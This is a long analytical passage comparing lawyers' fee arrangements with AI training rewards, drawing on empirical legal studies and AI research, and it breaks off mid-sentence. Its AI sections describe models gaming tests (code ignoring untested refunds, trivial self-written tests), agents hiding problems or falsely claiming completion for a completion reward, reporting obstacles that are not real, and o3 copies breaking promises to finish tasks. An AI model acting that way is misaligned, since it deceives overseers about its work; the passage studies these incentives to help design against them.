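Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) analysed charging by the token in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The model might produce "contract" as a single token, while the provider reports "con" and "tract" and charges for two. The customer receives the same word either way and cannot prove which count is right.

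The researchers considered requiring providers to reveal more about how the model generated its text. They showed that this requirement makes it computationally hard to find the most profitable false count that would not raise suspicion. But a dishonest provider could settle for a less profitable one, and they built a quick method that could still overcharge customers substantially while looking plausible.

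One proposal is to charge by the character instead of by the token. Customers can count characters themselves, so a provider would gain nothing by misreporting tokens. It could still offer a wordier model and charge more for the longer answers.

The work shows that providers could profit by overcharging in this way, but not that any has done so. The comparison with hourly billing is still close, because the provider wants money, knows more than the customer and reports its own count. Research on law firms is a better guide to these companies than to the models they train.

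### How close the parallel is

Hourly fees lead to unnecessary work and summed rewards lead to repeated steps for the same reason. Each item that looks acceptable adds to the total, and nobody deducts the unnecessary ones. The AI experiments support this explanation more strongly than the legal studies do, because the AI researchers changed the reward directly. Helland and Klick compared courts that already differed, and Choi, Erickson and Pritchard inferred padding from the number of law firms.

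Only part of the legal evidence applies to AI training. A model has to write a step to earn a score for it, whereas a lawyer can bill for an hour they never worked. Ross's question about unnecessary work is therefore more relevant to training than his questions about double billing. Delay is also a weaker parallel. A lawyer paid by the lodestar waits because a trial date is approaching and a loss would cancel the fee, but the experiments on step rewards include no opponent or comparable deadline.

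Padding should also be easier to prevent in AI. A developer can change the training program to reward the lowest step score instead of the sum, whereas a client could hardly pay a lawyer according to the worst hour on the bill. However, a system rewarded this way can gain by leaving out difficult work, and a grader who checks only the written steps may not notice what is missing.

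## Reduced effort when a finished piece of work earns a fixed payment

Under a flat fee, a lawyer has no reason to pad hours and keeps any time saved by working efficiently. The payer knows the cost in advance and has no hours to dispute.

Supporters also argue that flat fees are fair over time. In 1998, when the UK government planned flat fees for less serious criminal cases in Scotland, the minister Henry McLeish predicted "some element of swings and roundabouts", meaning that gains would make up for losses. Tata and Stephen (2007) describe the reasoning in *When paying the piper gets the 'wrong' tune*. If a lawyer values an hour at £50 and receives £500 for each case, the lawyer gains £300 on a case that needs four hours and loses £300 on one that needs sixteen.

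These gains and losses balance only for lawyers with many cases. They also balance only if the lawyer spends sixteen hours on the hard case. A lawyer who spends four hours on each case gains £600 instead of breaking even.

### How paying for one task can weaken another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a general model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from the fact that most jobs have several parts, some of which are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

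In the model, the agent decides how much effort, t, to put into each task. This effort is worth B(t) to the principal and costs the agent C(t). The principal cannot see the effort, only imperfect measures of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. If the principal can measure just one task, the best bonus rate, α, makes this total as large as possible:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r α² σ²

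Here r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measure. The last term is the cost of making the agent's income depend on luck. The principal must also account for the agent choosing t in its own interest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study agents who find an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on any other, so a bonus for one task draws their attention away from the rest.

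For example, suppose a lawyer is willing to spend ten hours on a case without a bonus. The client needs the lawyer to file documents and interview witnesses, and each task is useless without the other. The value to the client is $40 × hours on documents × hours on witnesses. The payer can measure only the work on documents. The lawyer might respond to a bonus for that work as follows:

| Payment | Hours on documents | Hours on witnesses | Value to the client |
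|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum only | 5 | 5 | $1,000 |
| Small bonus for documents | 10 | 2 | $800 |
| Large bonus for documents | 14 | 0 | $0 |

The bonus makes the lawyer work longer and leaves the client worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the principal can measure one task well. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be for other tasks that compete with it for effort. An employer can also give the tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one task cannot draw effort from another.

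This does not support flat fees, because a flat fee for each case is not a fixed wage. A lawyer on flat fees earns twice as much for closing ten cases as for closing five, while a salaried lawyer earns the same. The flat fee is closer to a factory's piece rate, which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect to raise output and lower quality when quality is hard to measure. For a defence lawyer, closing the case is measured, while the quality of the defence mostly isn't.

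Philadelphia's fees for court-appointed lawyers in murder cases were close to the example in the table. A lawyer received $1,333 for a case that ended before trial or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Extra days of preparation added nothing to the fee. Judges and lawyers interviewed for *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) said that appointed lawyers did relatively little preparation and were more likely to go to trial.

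The city assigned every fifth murder defendant to salaried public defenders instead. Anderson and Heaton found that having a public defender reduced the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. The difference cannot all be due to the fee, because the public defenders also worked in pairs, had their own investigators and did not depend on judges for their next case.

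### Six counties in North Carolina

North Carolina provides a more direct test because six counties there changed how they paid assigned counsel in June 2017. They replaced hourly pay with a flat fee for each case closed in District Court, which mainly handles misdemeanours. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compares these counties with 74 that kept hourly fees. Officials had based the flat fees on the average hours each type of case took, so a typical case paid about as much as before. Lee could therefore study the effect of how lawyers were paid largely separately from the effect of how much they were paid.

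Lee expected the effect to depend on how much lawyers care about their clients. In his model, θ is the weight a lawyer gives to the client's result, from 0 for none to 1 for complete devotion. The lawyer's effort, e, beyond a basic minimum satisfies one of these conditions:

hourly fee: (1 − θ) × w × H′(e) + θ × X′(e) = γe

flat fee: θ × X′(e) = γe

The hourly rate is w, H′(e) is the number of hours that a little more effort adds, and X′(e) is how much that effort helps the client. The right-hand side is the burden of the extra effort on the lawyer. A flat fee removes the financial reward for effort, so concern for the client is the lawyer's only remaining reason to make it.

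Suppose e is measured in hours, the rate is $60 an hour, each extra hour is worth $100 to the client, and γ is 10. A lawyer with θ = 0.5 works eight extra hours under the hourly fee and five under the flat fee. A more devoted lawyer, with θ = 0.9, works 9.6 extra hours under the hourly fee and nine under the flat fee.

Lee matched court records to the lawyers' fee applications for 165,526 cases assigned between 2015 and 2019. He used difference-in-differences and controlled for the charge, the defendant's characteristics, the county and the individual lawyer. The flat fee had these estimated effects:

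| Measure | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant convicted | +4.7 percentage points | +11% |
| Defendant pleaded guilty | +4.7 points | +12% |
| Case dismissed | −4.0 points | −7.5% |
| Defendant incarcerated | +4.6 points | +37% |
| Case closed on the day lawyer and defendant first met | +4.3 points | +36% |
| Time taken to close the case | −27 days | −25% |
| Hours the lawyer reported | | −11% |

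Out of every thousand defendants, about 47 more were convicted and 46 more went to jail or prison. Lee attributes this mainly to lawyers putting in less effort and settling for guilty pleas.

The fall in reported hours is the weakest part of the evidence, since lawyers may have stopped exaggerating. Lee argues against this explanation, citing a state survey in which 46% of assigned counsel said they underreported their hours on some cases each month, partly to avoid the embarrassment of a judge cutting their claims in open court. He also found that lawyers were 19 percentage points less likely to report a whole number of hours after the change, and he suggests that their records may have become more accurate. But greater accuracy could also mean they had stopped rounding up. Court dates, which are harder to distort, also point to less effort.

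Officials picked the six counties from the middle of a ranking of defendants' results and preferred those with enough lawyers to cope if some left, so the choice was not random. Before the change, however, results in these counties had followed much the same trend as elsewhere. Lee also picked six counties at random a thousand times and calculated the effect of an imaginary fee change in each group. Judged against these estimates, the real increase in incarceration was statistically significant at the 5% level or better, and the other changes in defendants' results at the 10% level or better.

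Lee found no significant change in the number or experience of the lawyers taking cases, although those with steady private work became more likely to leave. His estimates control for the individual lawyer, so they mostly reflect changes in how the same people worked. Male lawyers reported about 14% fewer hours, while the change for female lawyers was close to zero. Lee suggests that the women may have cared more about their clients, which would mean a higher θ in his model.

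Lee could not observe which defendants were guilty, so the results do not show how many of the extra convictions were wrongful. It is still hard to see how the extra jail sentences could have served the clients. The state did not save money on defence either, because it had set the fees to match average hours. He estimates that the six counties had about 211 more incarcerations a year, which would cost about $20,000 if each lasted a day and $3 million if each lasted 150 days.

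Two of the six counties withdrew from the programme in early 2019. Lee is preparing a new draft, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, whose abstract gives the same main estimates.

### Why South Carolina's results differ

South Carolina replaced hourly pay for assigned counsel with a flat fee of $900 a case in November 2012. *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense* (Schwall, 2017) found that reported hours fell by 48%, controlling for the lawyer, the county and the seriousness of the charge. Lawyers were 25% less likely to go to court, and those who did spent about 30% less time there. Time in court is harder to inflate because other people can see it, so lawyers probably changed how they worked as well as the hours they reported.

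Defendants' outcomes did not measurably worsen. Schwall compared private lawyers with salaried public defenders, whose pay had not changed, in ten of the state's 46 counties. Sentences for the private lawyers' clients became about three months shorter relative to those for the public defenders' clients, but chance could easily explain the difference. He found no significant change in guilty pleas or in how often cases ended with a lesser charge.

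On the face of it, a 48% cut in hours did no harm in South Carolina, while an 11% cut did serious harm in North Carolina. The two reforms and the two studies differed in several ways:

| | North Carolina | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the flat fee | About the same as average hourly pay | About $100 a case above the old average |
| Choice of lawyers | Lawyers on the county list took cases in turn, before and after | Compulsory service gave way to lawyers whom the state selected |
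| Prospect of future cases | Lawyers stayed on the list unless they fell below its standards | Lawyers had to apply again each year |
| Comparison for hours | Counties that kept hourly fees | The same state before the change |
| Comparison for defendants' results | Counties that kept hourly fees | Public defenders |

Schwall emphasises the prospect of future cases, and uses a model of plea bargaining to explain why it matters. A prosecutor offers a sentence in return for a guilty plea, and the lawyer decides whether to recommend it. Let p be the chance of conviction at trial, x the sentence that would follow, and k the weight the lawyer gives to money relative to the client's freedom. The longest sentence that the lawyer will accept is:

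flat fee: p × x + k × cost of preparing for trial

hourly fee: p × x − k × profit from preparing for trial

Suppose a conviction at trial would bring 60 months in prison, and the lawyer treats $1,000 as equal to two months of the client's sentence. A lawyer on a flat fee would spend $2,000 worth of time on a trial and have a 60% chance of losing, so would accept a plea deal of up to 36 + 4 = 40 months. A lawyer paid by the hour would prepare more thoroughly and cut the chance of losing to 50%. That lawyer would also make a $1,500 profit from the trial, so would accept at most 30 − 3 = 27 months. The prosecutor can therefore demand 13 more months from the client whose lawyer has a flat fee.

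The possibility of losing the contract can close this gap. Suppose the lawyer on the flat fee expects that a strong defence at trial would bring in $3,000 of future work. The lawyer now puts in $2,500 worth of preparation, because the future work more than covers that cost. The preparation reduces the chance of losing at trial to 50%, so the longest acceptable sentence falls to 30 − 1 = 29 months.

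Schwall found no significant difference in felony sentences after guilty pleas. This is consistent with the explanation above but is weak evidence for it, because the same result would appear if lawyers ignored both incentives or if the state had selected better lawyers. Sentences were about 11% longer when the lawyer had obtained a lesser charge and about 11% shorter otherwise, but neither difference was statistically significant. Schwall speculates that lawyers may have sought lesser charges as visible proof of effort even when the client's sentence was no better, in which case the renewal decision had created another multitask problem.

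A gap in the data may explain more of the conflict. Schwall could not tell which of the private lawyers' clients had a lawyer paid by the state. He treated them all as if the reform applied to them, and acknowledged that this probably made any effect look smaller. He estimates that guilty pleas fell by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.6. If the state paid for only half of these cases, an increase as large as Lee's 4.7 points would appear as 2.35 points, which is inside that range. The same harm could therefore have occurred in South Carolina without Schwall detecting it.

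The fall in hours is also uncertain. It was 33% when Schwall compared only the year before the change with the year after, and the state stopped checking hours closely once they no longer affected payment. Lee's study is better evidence on the effect of a flat fee by itself, because South Carolina, the state Schwall studied, changed its lawyers, their contracts and their fees together. Schwall's study leaves open the possibility that selecting lawyers carefully and renewing their contracts yearly can prevent much of the damage.

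### Scotland's fixed payments

Scotland changed how it paid solicitors and cut the amount it paid them at the same time. From April 1999, a solicitor in a sheriff court, where most of the less serious criminal cases were heard, received £500 for all the work from a not guilty plea to the first half hour of a trial. The government set the payments to reduce spending on these cases by about 21%.

Solicitors had previously charged for each piece of work. They could claim £21 an hour for interviewing prosecution witnesses while hiring agents to do it for about £8, and a few had abused this. Once the cost came out of the fixed payment, interviews declined sharply. One solicitor told Tata and Stephen that he hired agents for his first four cases under the new system, then stopped after receiving their bills. Solicitors relied more on informal summaries of the evidence, which the prosecution did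 not always provide.

Many solicitors also spent less time with their clients. In a survey of 62 defence solicitors, almost a third admitted that they had less contact with clients than before, and half believed this was true of other solicitors. Two thirds thought defence work had become less effective. The reform had lowered their average payment per case, so they had reason to criticise it, but most of the prosecutors interviewed also saw some decline.

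Lower fees encouraged firms to take more cases. *Fixed payments* (Tata and Stephen, 2006) reports that by 2001–02 the average firm handled 38% more legally aided cases than before the reform, and its fee income had risen by 37%. Part of the increase occurred because fewer firms were doing the work.

Legally aided cases also rose from 44% to 53% of complaints, the documents that begin a prosecution. Tata and Stephen think this was partly because solicitors began to claim for work as separate cases. Solicitors could previously add a minor related matter to the bill for the main case, but under the new system a separate application could bring in another £500. Tata and Stephen stress that claiming separately was not necessarily improper and that they could not be certain of the cause of the rise.

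An increase of this size can cancel most of the saving from a lower fee. Suppose that, out of 1,000 complaints, the number of cases receiving legal aid rises from 440 to 530 while the average payment falls by a fifth, from £625 to £500. Total spending then falls only from £275,000 to £265,000. In Scotland, total spending fell at first and then rose again. Lawyers on a flat fee can still earn more by taking on more cases, even though they can't by adding hours to a case.

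The reform also delayed some guilty pleas. Solicitors received the full payment only if the defendant first pleaded not guilty, and the payment did not increase after that until a trial had lasted half an hour. Solicitors explained that the most profitable course was to enter a not guilty plea, do little work, and have the client plead guilty at a hearing before the trial. Tata and Stephen found that the fixed payments increased the share of cases ending at this hearing by 3.5 percentage points, after allowing for an earlier change that had made the hearing compulsory. Most of the increase came from cases that would otherwise have ended sooner.

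Scotland's experience supports Lee's finding that lawyers do less when extra work earns nothing, but it does not show how much of the decline came from the form of payment rather than the cut in pay. Tata and Stephen could not say whether wrongful convictions increased. They expect money to influence solicitors most when neither of two courses of action is clearly right. Kritzer gives a similar explanation of how lawyers drift towards the option that pays better.

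### Weaker lawyers or weaker incentives

Low fees might also harm defendants by driving good lawyers away. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, tried to separate this effect from that of reduced effort, using 64,209 felony charges in Bexar County, Texas. Defendants with assigned counsel were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than those who hired a lawyer.

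Many of the county's lawyers took both kinds of client, so the researchers could compare each lawyer's results for the two kinds in the same year. Differences between the cases, such as the charge and the defendant's record, explained about 44% of the gap in convictions. About 46% remained after the researchers also accounted for differences between lawyers. The quality of the lawyers who took assigned cases explained at most 37% of the gap in any result they studied.

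Reduced effort plausibly explains much of the rest. The same lawyers finished assigned cases about 13% faster than similar cases for clients who had hired them. In a survey of 93 local lawyers, those who gave figures for both kinds of felony case reported spending 16.3 hours on an assigned case and 26.7 on one for a paying client. Matching defendants with lawyers more like those paying clients chose, for example in race or experience, did little to improve results. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (2021), the published version, concludes that reforms should address moral hazard, economists' term for taking less care when someone else bears the consequences.

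This evidence is more about incentives in general than about flat fees. Clients in San Antonio who hired their own lawyers often paid flat fees too, but much larger ones. One firm charged between $1,000 and $4,000 for a minor drug case, while an assigned lawyer could receive $500 for a guilty plea. At a market rate of $200 an hour, $500 pays for two and a half hours of work.

Agan and colleagues found suggestive evidence that lawyers also respond to which case outcomes earn the flat fee. Before July 2009, assigned lawyers could generally choose a flat fee only if the client accepted a plea bargain. If they got the case dismissed, they had to claim by the hour and risk a judge cutting the claim. The county then extended the flat fee to dismissals. Dismissals did not noticeably increase, but assigned lawyers' clients became less likely to plead guilty, relative to the same lawyers' paying clients.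 They also became more likely to receive deferred adjudication, under which a court drops the case if the defendant stays out of trouble.

### Completion rewards in AI

None of these studies of lawyers discusses AI, so applying them to completion rewards, which score finished work against a stated specification, is an inference. Lee's lawyers did less partly to save themselves effort, which a model in training has no reason to do. The multitask model applies more directly. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it doesn't reinforce a quality that the specification omits. It will remove that quality if it makes a passing score less likely or takes up space needed for something the grader checks.

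Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, weaker rewards for the measured task, is harder to apply to AI training. A person on a fixed wage may still do good work out of conscience, but a model learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. Halving the points for a checklist does not help if the checklist is the only reward, because the attempt that satisfies the most items still scores highest. The developer has to find a way to judge the quality that the checklist doesn't measure, or rely on what the model learned in earlier training.

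Suppose a developer asks for a summary of medical research and scores it on a ten-item checklist that includes a clear recommendation. A careful summary, which explains that the studies are too weak to support a recommendation, satisfies nine items, while a careless one that makes a recommendation anyway satisfies all ten. Training favours the careless summary, although the careful one would be more useful to a doctor. The developer can rewrite that item after noticing the problem, but a checklist covers only the failings its author thought of.

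Code can also pass its tests without doing what it was meant to do. Suppose a shop needs a billing program, and the tests cover sales but not refunds. Programs that handle refunds pass 85% of the time because they are more complicated, while programs that ignore refunds pass 95% of the time. If a model learns by imitating its attempts that passed, each round of training multiplies the odds that a program ignores refunds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. If a tenth of the programs ignore refunds at first, about half will after twenty rounds. This can happen without the model deliberately gaming the tests.

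The programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues closely matches the multitask model. Their grader did not score how much of the problem the agent's tests covered, and ordinary training led the agent towards trivial tests because its later program could pass them easily. MONA prevented this by removing a reward that competed with coverage, without adding one for coverage itself.

A completion reward can also encourage an agent to claim falsely that it finished the work or to leave problems out of its report. Suppose an agent cannot find a file it needs. An honest report that the task is unfinished earns 0.3, and a report that hides the problem earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 otherwise. Hiding the problem scores better on average unless the grader catches it more than 70% of the time. If the developer also deducts a point each time the grader catches a hidden problem, that threshold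 falls to 35%.

In Bexar County, assigned lawyers entered fewer guilty pleas once other ways of closing a case earned the same fee. This suggests that another remedy is to give an agent full credit for accurately reporting that a task cannot be done. But an agent could exploit this too, by reporting obstacles that it could have overcome. Rewarding each completed item carries a risk similar to that of the Scottish payments, because an agent could get more reward by dividing one repair into several.

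The closest evidence on whether such a reward causes dishonesty is Højmark and colleagues' experiment on copies of intermediate o3 models. A late version usually broke a promise in order to finish its task if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, but rarely did so if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. Since the copies differed only in the documents they had read, their beliefs about the reward must have caused most of the gap. But the experiment changed beliefs about the reward rather than the reward itself, and it measured broken promises rather than false reports.

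None of the AI research described here shows that rewarding completion causes models to overstate their work. A direct test would train identical models on the same tasks, some of them impossible, and vary only whether an honest report of failure earns credit.

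## Effort and early settlement when pay depends on the result

Johnson predicted that contingent fee lawyers would do too little work, because they bear the whole cost of each extra hour and keep only a share of what it brings in. Critics add that these lawyers settle cases that ought to go to trial. The two claims need separate evidence, because a lawyer can do little work and still hold out for a high settlement.

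### One case, two stopping points

A footnote in Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985), in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, describes a lawyer who can settle a case for $6,000 after twenty hours of work. Going to trial would take another forty hours and might double the recovery. With a one-third fee, the choice looks like this:

| | Settle after 20 hours | Go to trial, 60 hours in all | Gain from the extra 40 hours |
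|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Client keeps | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Lawyer's fee | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Fee per hour | $100 | $67 | $50 |

The footnote gives the averages of $100 and $67 an hour, but the lawyer's decision depends on the $50 an hour for the extra forty hours, shown in the last column. If other work pays $75 an hour, the lawyer could earn $3,000 elsewhere in that time, so settling leaves the lawyer $1,000 better off and the client $4,000 worse off. Together they lose $3,000, because they give up $6,000 to save time worth $3,000. The lawyer would go to trial only if the fee were more than half the recovery.

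The answer depends on what the lawyer's time is worth. A lawyer with few other cases, who could earn only $40 an hour elsewhere, would go to trial. Johnson concluded that the lawyers most in demand have the strongest reason to stop work early, although an expert may achieve more in twenty hours than an average lawyer does in sixty. He also pointed out that stopping work early need not mean settling early. A contingent fee lawyer may be content to leave a file untouched until the eve of trial if waiting takes no work, whereas a lawyer paid by the lodestar can earn more from the delay.

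The right amount of work is harder to determine. A client on a contingent fee pays nothing for extra hours, so she wants them as long as they add anything to the recovery. If the forty hours would raise the recovery by only $1,500, she would still gain $1,000, but the work would take $3,000 of the lawyer's time. Settling would then leave the client worse off, but the client and lawyer better off in total. Kritzer and colleagues thought this made the alter ego lawyer a poor standard for contingent fees, and instead compared the hours that lawyers worked under each fee.

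### Hours worked under each fee

They used interviews with 371 hourly lawyers and 267 contingent fee lawyers, whose cases came from a random sample in twelve state and federal courts. The lawyers reported their hours and estimated how much was at stake. The researchers then used 30 characteristics of the case, client and lawyer to predict how long each kind of lawyer would spend on the same case.

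The researchers predicted that an hourly lawyer would spend 49.5 hours on the average case in the sample and a contingent fee lawyer 45.7. In cases worth $6,000 or less, contingent fee lawyers spent significantly less time than hourly lawyers. At $6,000 the gap was seven hours, or nearly 22% of the time an hourly lawyer would spend. The median case in state courts at the time involved about $4,500, so cases this small were common. In larger cases, the researchers found no significant gap, though the estimates weakly suggested that contingent fee lawyers might work longer.

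The simple theory does not predict this pattern, because a one-third share should weaken the incentive in a large case just as it does in a small one. Contingent fee lawyers did respond to money, since their hours rose faster with the stakes than hourly lawyers' did. But that does not explain why they would catch up with hourly lawyers. Perhaps clients paying by the hour refuse to fund all the work a large case could use. Kritzer and colleagues doubted this, because those clients were mostly organisations that could afford the risk.

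The seven-hour gap could mean that contingent fee lawyers did too little work, that hourly lawyers did too much, or both. It does not show that clients lost money. In a separate analysis, the researchers found no relationship between a contingent fee lawyer's hours and the result, which is evidence against the idea that seven more hours would have helped.

The comparison also makes it hard to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of which side a lawyer represented, because contingent fee lawyers nearly always represented plaintiffs, while 71% of the hourly lawyers represented defendants. For example, hourly lawyers spent about nine hours responding to each brief from the other side and contingent fee lawyers about four, but hourly lawyers who represented plaintiffs also spent about four. The lawyers were recalling cases that had closed about two years earlier, and the researchers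 left out 388 lawyers who gave no figure for the stakes. Estimates for large cases were less precise, so the study could have missed a real difference in them.

A summary from the Civil Litigation Research Project, which collected the interviews, goes further than the article and says that the two kinds of lawyer seem to behave similarly. It also reports that plaintiffs did better when their lawyers emphasised settlement.

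The main earlier evidence was Douglas Rosenthal's 1974 study of sixty personal injury cases in New York. Kritzer and colleagues read it as giving some support to the view that contingent fee lawyers do too little. Rosenthal was also interested in what clients could do about this. *Who's Lawyer, Who's Client* (Flood 2008) describes Rosenthal's contrast between a traditional relationship, in which the lawyer takes control, and a participatory one, in which the client helps to make decisions. Lawyers preferred the traditional kind. Johnson concluded from the study that clients can sometimes benefit from monitoring their lawyers, and suspected that monitoring works better for pushing a reluctant lawyer than for restraining an overzealous one. The later project, which had a much larger sample, found no sign that client control changed the time lawyers spent.

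### Whether lawyers settle too cheaply

Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, in *Contingency Fee Conflicts*, argue that contingent fees lead to "quick kill" settlements. Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 at trial, and the lawyer, on a one-third fee, would bear trial costs of $15,000. The client can expect $40,000 from a trial. She would keep the same amount from a $60,000 settlement, so she should refuse anything lower. The lawyer can expect a $20,000 fee from a trial, or $5,000 after costs, and so does better with any settlement above $15,000, a quarter of the client's minimum.

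In the same example, the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on a trial, so the defendant would pay at most $60,000 to avoid one. The lawyer's and client's interests therefore conflict over any offer above $15,000 and below $60,000.

Part of this conflict disappears if we count the cost of the trial. The client and lawyer together can expect $60,000 from a trial that costs $15,000, so any settlement above $45,000 leaves them better off as a pair. The client rejects an offer of $50,000 only because the lawyer would pay for the trial. But if the lawyer takes an offer between $15,000 and $45,000, the lawyer gains less than the client loses.

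Clients have the final say on settlement, but Calandrillo and colleagues argue that lawyers can usually steer them. A lawyer can describe the same trial as a 40% chance of winning something or a 60% chance of getting nothing, and the second description makes a settlement offer look better. *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem* (Watanabe, 2007) cites a survey of Florida malpractice plaintiffs in which clients settled every time their lawyer advised accepting an offer, and 4.8% of the time when the lawyer advised against it. The survey shows how much lawyers' advice matters, but not whether the advice was bad.

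Calandrillo and colleagues also point to estate agents, who earn a percentage of the sale price. When agents sold their own homes, they left them on the market ten days longer than clients' homes and got about 3% more. The comparison is useful because the same people keep all of the gain in one case and only a small part of it in the other. But an agent's share is about 1.5%, far smaller than a lawyer's third, so agents have a stronger temptation to finish early.

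Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers*, found a gap in the usual argument, which treats the lawyer's work at trial as fixed, like the forty hours in the $6,000 case. In practice, a lawyer who keeps only a share of the award would also put less work into the trial. A defendant who expects this will pay less to avoid trial. The lawyer must then choose between a low demand that every defendant would accept and a high demand that only some would.

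In their example, a win at trial is worth $15,000, the lawyer's time is worth $100 an hour, and the contingent fee is 25%. The lawyer can prepare for ten hours and have a 30% chance of winning, or for ninety hours and have a 90% chance. A trial would cost the defendant $3,000 with a probability of 60%, or $15,000 with a probability of 40%, and only the defendant knows which. They compare the contingent fee lawyer with a well-informed client who pays by the hour and makes the decisions herself:

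| | Informed client paying by the hour | Contingent fee lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work if there is a trial | 90 | 10 |
| Average award at trial | $13,500 | $4,500 |
| Most a defendant with low costs would pay | $16,500 | $7,500 |
| Most a defendant with high costs would pay | $28,500 | $19,500 |
| Best demand | $16,500 | $19,500 |
| Chance of settling | 100% | 40% |

A demand of $7,500 would bring the lawyer a certain fee of $1,875. A demand of $19,500 brings $4,875 if the defendant has high costs, and otherwise leads to a trial worth only $125 to the lawyer. The larger demand brings $2,025 on average, so the lawyer chooses it. The lawyer therefore asks for more and settles less often than the informed client would, which is the opposite of settling early for a small sum.

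The reversal is sensitive to the chance of high costs, which is 40% in this example. With the other numbers unchanged, the lawyer is less willing to settle than the informed client only when that chance is between about 37% and 50%. At 35%, the lawyer would do better with the low demand and would always settle. Above 50%, the informed client would hold out as well. Polinsky and Rubinfeld claim only that the bias can go either way.

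In their result, the client also does worse than an informed client would. She receives an average of $7,875 after the fee, while the informed client settles for $16,500 and pays nothing for a trial. The lawyer works ten hours at trial instead of ninety, whether the bias is toward settlement or against it. The prediction of reduced effort is therefore more secure than the prediction of easy settlement.

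A client who really controls the settlement may even bargain harder because of a contingent fee. In *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, Bebchuk and Guzman (1996) imagine a case with an expected judgment of $1,000 and a trial that needs $250 of legal work. A client paying by the hour would accept $750 to avoid the trial. A client on a contingent fee pays the same percentage whether the case settles or goes to trial, so she can refuse anything below $1,000, and a defendant who knows this has to offer more. But Bebchuk and Guzman accept that lawyers may have considerable control in the typical contingent fee case, and the Florida survey suggests that lawyers do.

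### Settled, tried and abandoned cases

Calandrillo and colleagues rely partly on Thomason's *Are Attorneys Paid What They're Worth?* (1991), a study of workers' compensation claims in New York. They report that workers with contingent fee lawyers settled more often and received less money than workers without a lawyer, but won more when their claims went to a hearing. They infer that the lawyers harmed clients by settling and helped them by taking claims to a hearing.

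The evidence for that interpretation is weak because it compares workers who had lawyers with workers who had none. Workers may have hired lawyers because their claims were in trouble, and Thomason's statistical controls may not have captured all of that difference. To measure the effect of the fee itself, a study would need similar workers whose lawyers charged by the hour. The state's compensation board may also have regulated the fees, in which case they were not purely contingent.

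They also argue that, because only 4% of injury and similar cases ended in a trial in 2005, the other 96% settled. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, explain why this does not follow. In a classic study of car insurance claims, 4% went to trial, but another 32% ended with no trial and no payment, so only 64% settled.

Helland and colleagues had better data, because contingent fee lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx must file a closing statement for every case. Of 292,689 cases that closed between 2004 and 2013, 84% settled, 13% ended when the client gave up, and just over 1% went to a trial or other ruling. The recoveries before fees were as follows:

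| | Settled | Decided by a court | Decided by a court, with some recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $89,168 | $92,534 | $315,187 |
| Median | $12,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

On average, then, a decided case brought in about 4% more than a settled one. Plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases, and a few very large awards pulled up the average. In the $6,000 case, by contrast, going to trial doubles the recovery. A client who dislikes risk would much prefer the typical settlement to the typical court decision, and the extra work of a trial is a further reason to settle.

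These figures cannot rule out low settlements, however, because the cases that settled differed from those that went to court. If defendants settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, settlements should be clearly larger than court awards, and equal averages would suggest that the clients who settled received too little. Helland and colleagues mention such selection but think the averages could also mean that there is little of it. The data include no lawyers paid by the hour for comparison.

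Watanabe tried to measure the conflict of interest directly, using the timing of dropped cases in Florida malpractice disputes between 1985 and 1999. A lawyer who thinks only of the client's recovery has no reason to drop a case that might still succeed, but one who counts the cost of each further month will drop some cases and settle others sooner. Watanabe built a bargaining model that represents the lawyer's motives as a number from 0 (complete devotion to the client's recovery) to 1 (pure self-interest), and found that 0.81 fitted the data best.

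He then simulated what would happen if the lawyer received the whole recovery and paid all the costs, as if the lawyer had bought the case. In the simulation, 7.4% of cases were dropped before a lawsuit, down from 11.3%. Average legal costs rose by about $1,700 and average payments by about $268,000. By these figures, lawyer and client together would be 23% better off, although the paper's introduction implies a smaller gain.

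The estimate of 0.81 is less precise than it looks. Watanabe had no data on what plaintiffs' lawyers spent, so he assumed that their costs followed the same pattern as defendants' costs. If plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than that, they would drop cases sooner even if their motives were less selfish. The model's estimate of the damages at stake is also far above the payments in the data, a problem Watanabe acknowledged in his working paper. Finally, the model predicts that capping the fee would shorten disputes and lead lawyers to drop more of them, the opposite of what Helland and Tabarrok found in real malpractice cases.

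The legal evidence therefore supports reduced effort in small cases, and leaves open how often clients lose money because of early settlement.

### Charging a model for length

The sources on legal fees do not discuss AI, so applying their reasoning to model training is an inference. In the $6,000 case, the lawyer settles because the forty hours could be spent on other work. A model in training has no other work to spend them on, so a reward that depends only on the result gives it no incentive to stop early.

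A charge for each token gives the model the lawyer's choice. Suppose a model can produce work worth $6,000 with twenty units of computing, or work worth $12,000 with sixty, and each unit really costs the developer $75. The reward is the value of the work minus a charge for length:

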